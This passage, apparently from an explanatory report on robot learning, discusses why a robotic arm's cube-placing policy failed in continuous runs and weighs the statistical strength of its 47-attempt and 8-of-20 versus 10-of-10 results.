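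The starting positions are one likely reason. In continuous operation, a second policy, rather than a person, usually put the cube back, and the placing policy had to start from wherever the cube landed. The arm's position also mattered. In early continuous runs, the placing policy failed all five attempts because each began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every demonstration had begun from the same home position. Telrandhe and Sharma fixed this before the 47 attempts by making the arm return home between attempts.

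The 47 attempts came from only five sessions of about ten minutes, over two days, and the researchers had to refit a wrist part partway through. Attempts within a session share the same lighting and wear, so they provide less information than 47 independent trials, and the interval should be wider. Small samples can still reveal a large difference. An earlier placing policy, trained on demonstrations spread over a wider area, succeeded in only 8 of 20 separate trials, while the later one succeeded in 10 of 10. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 time in 700.
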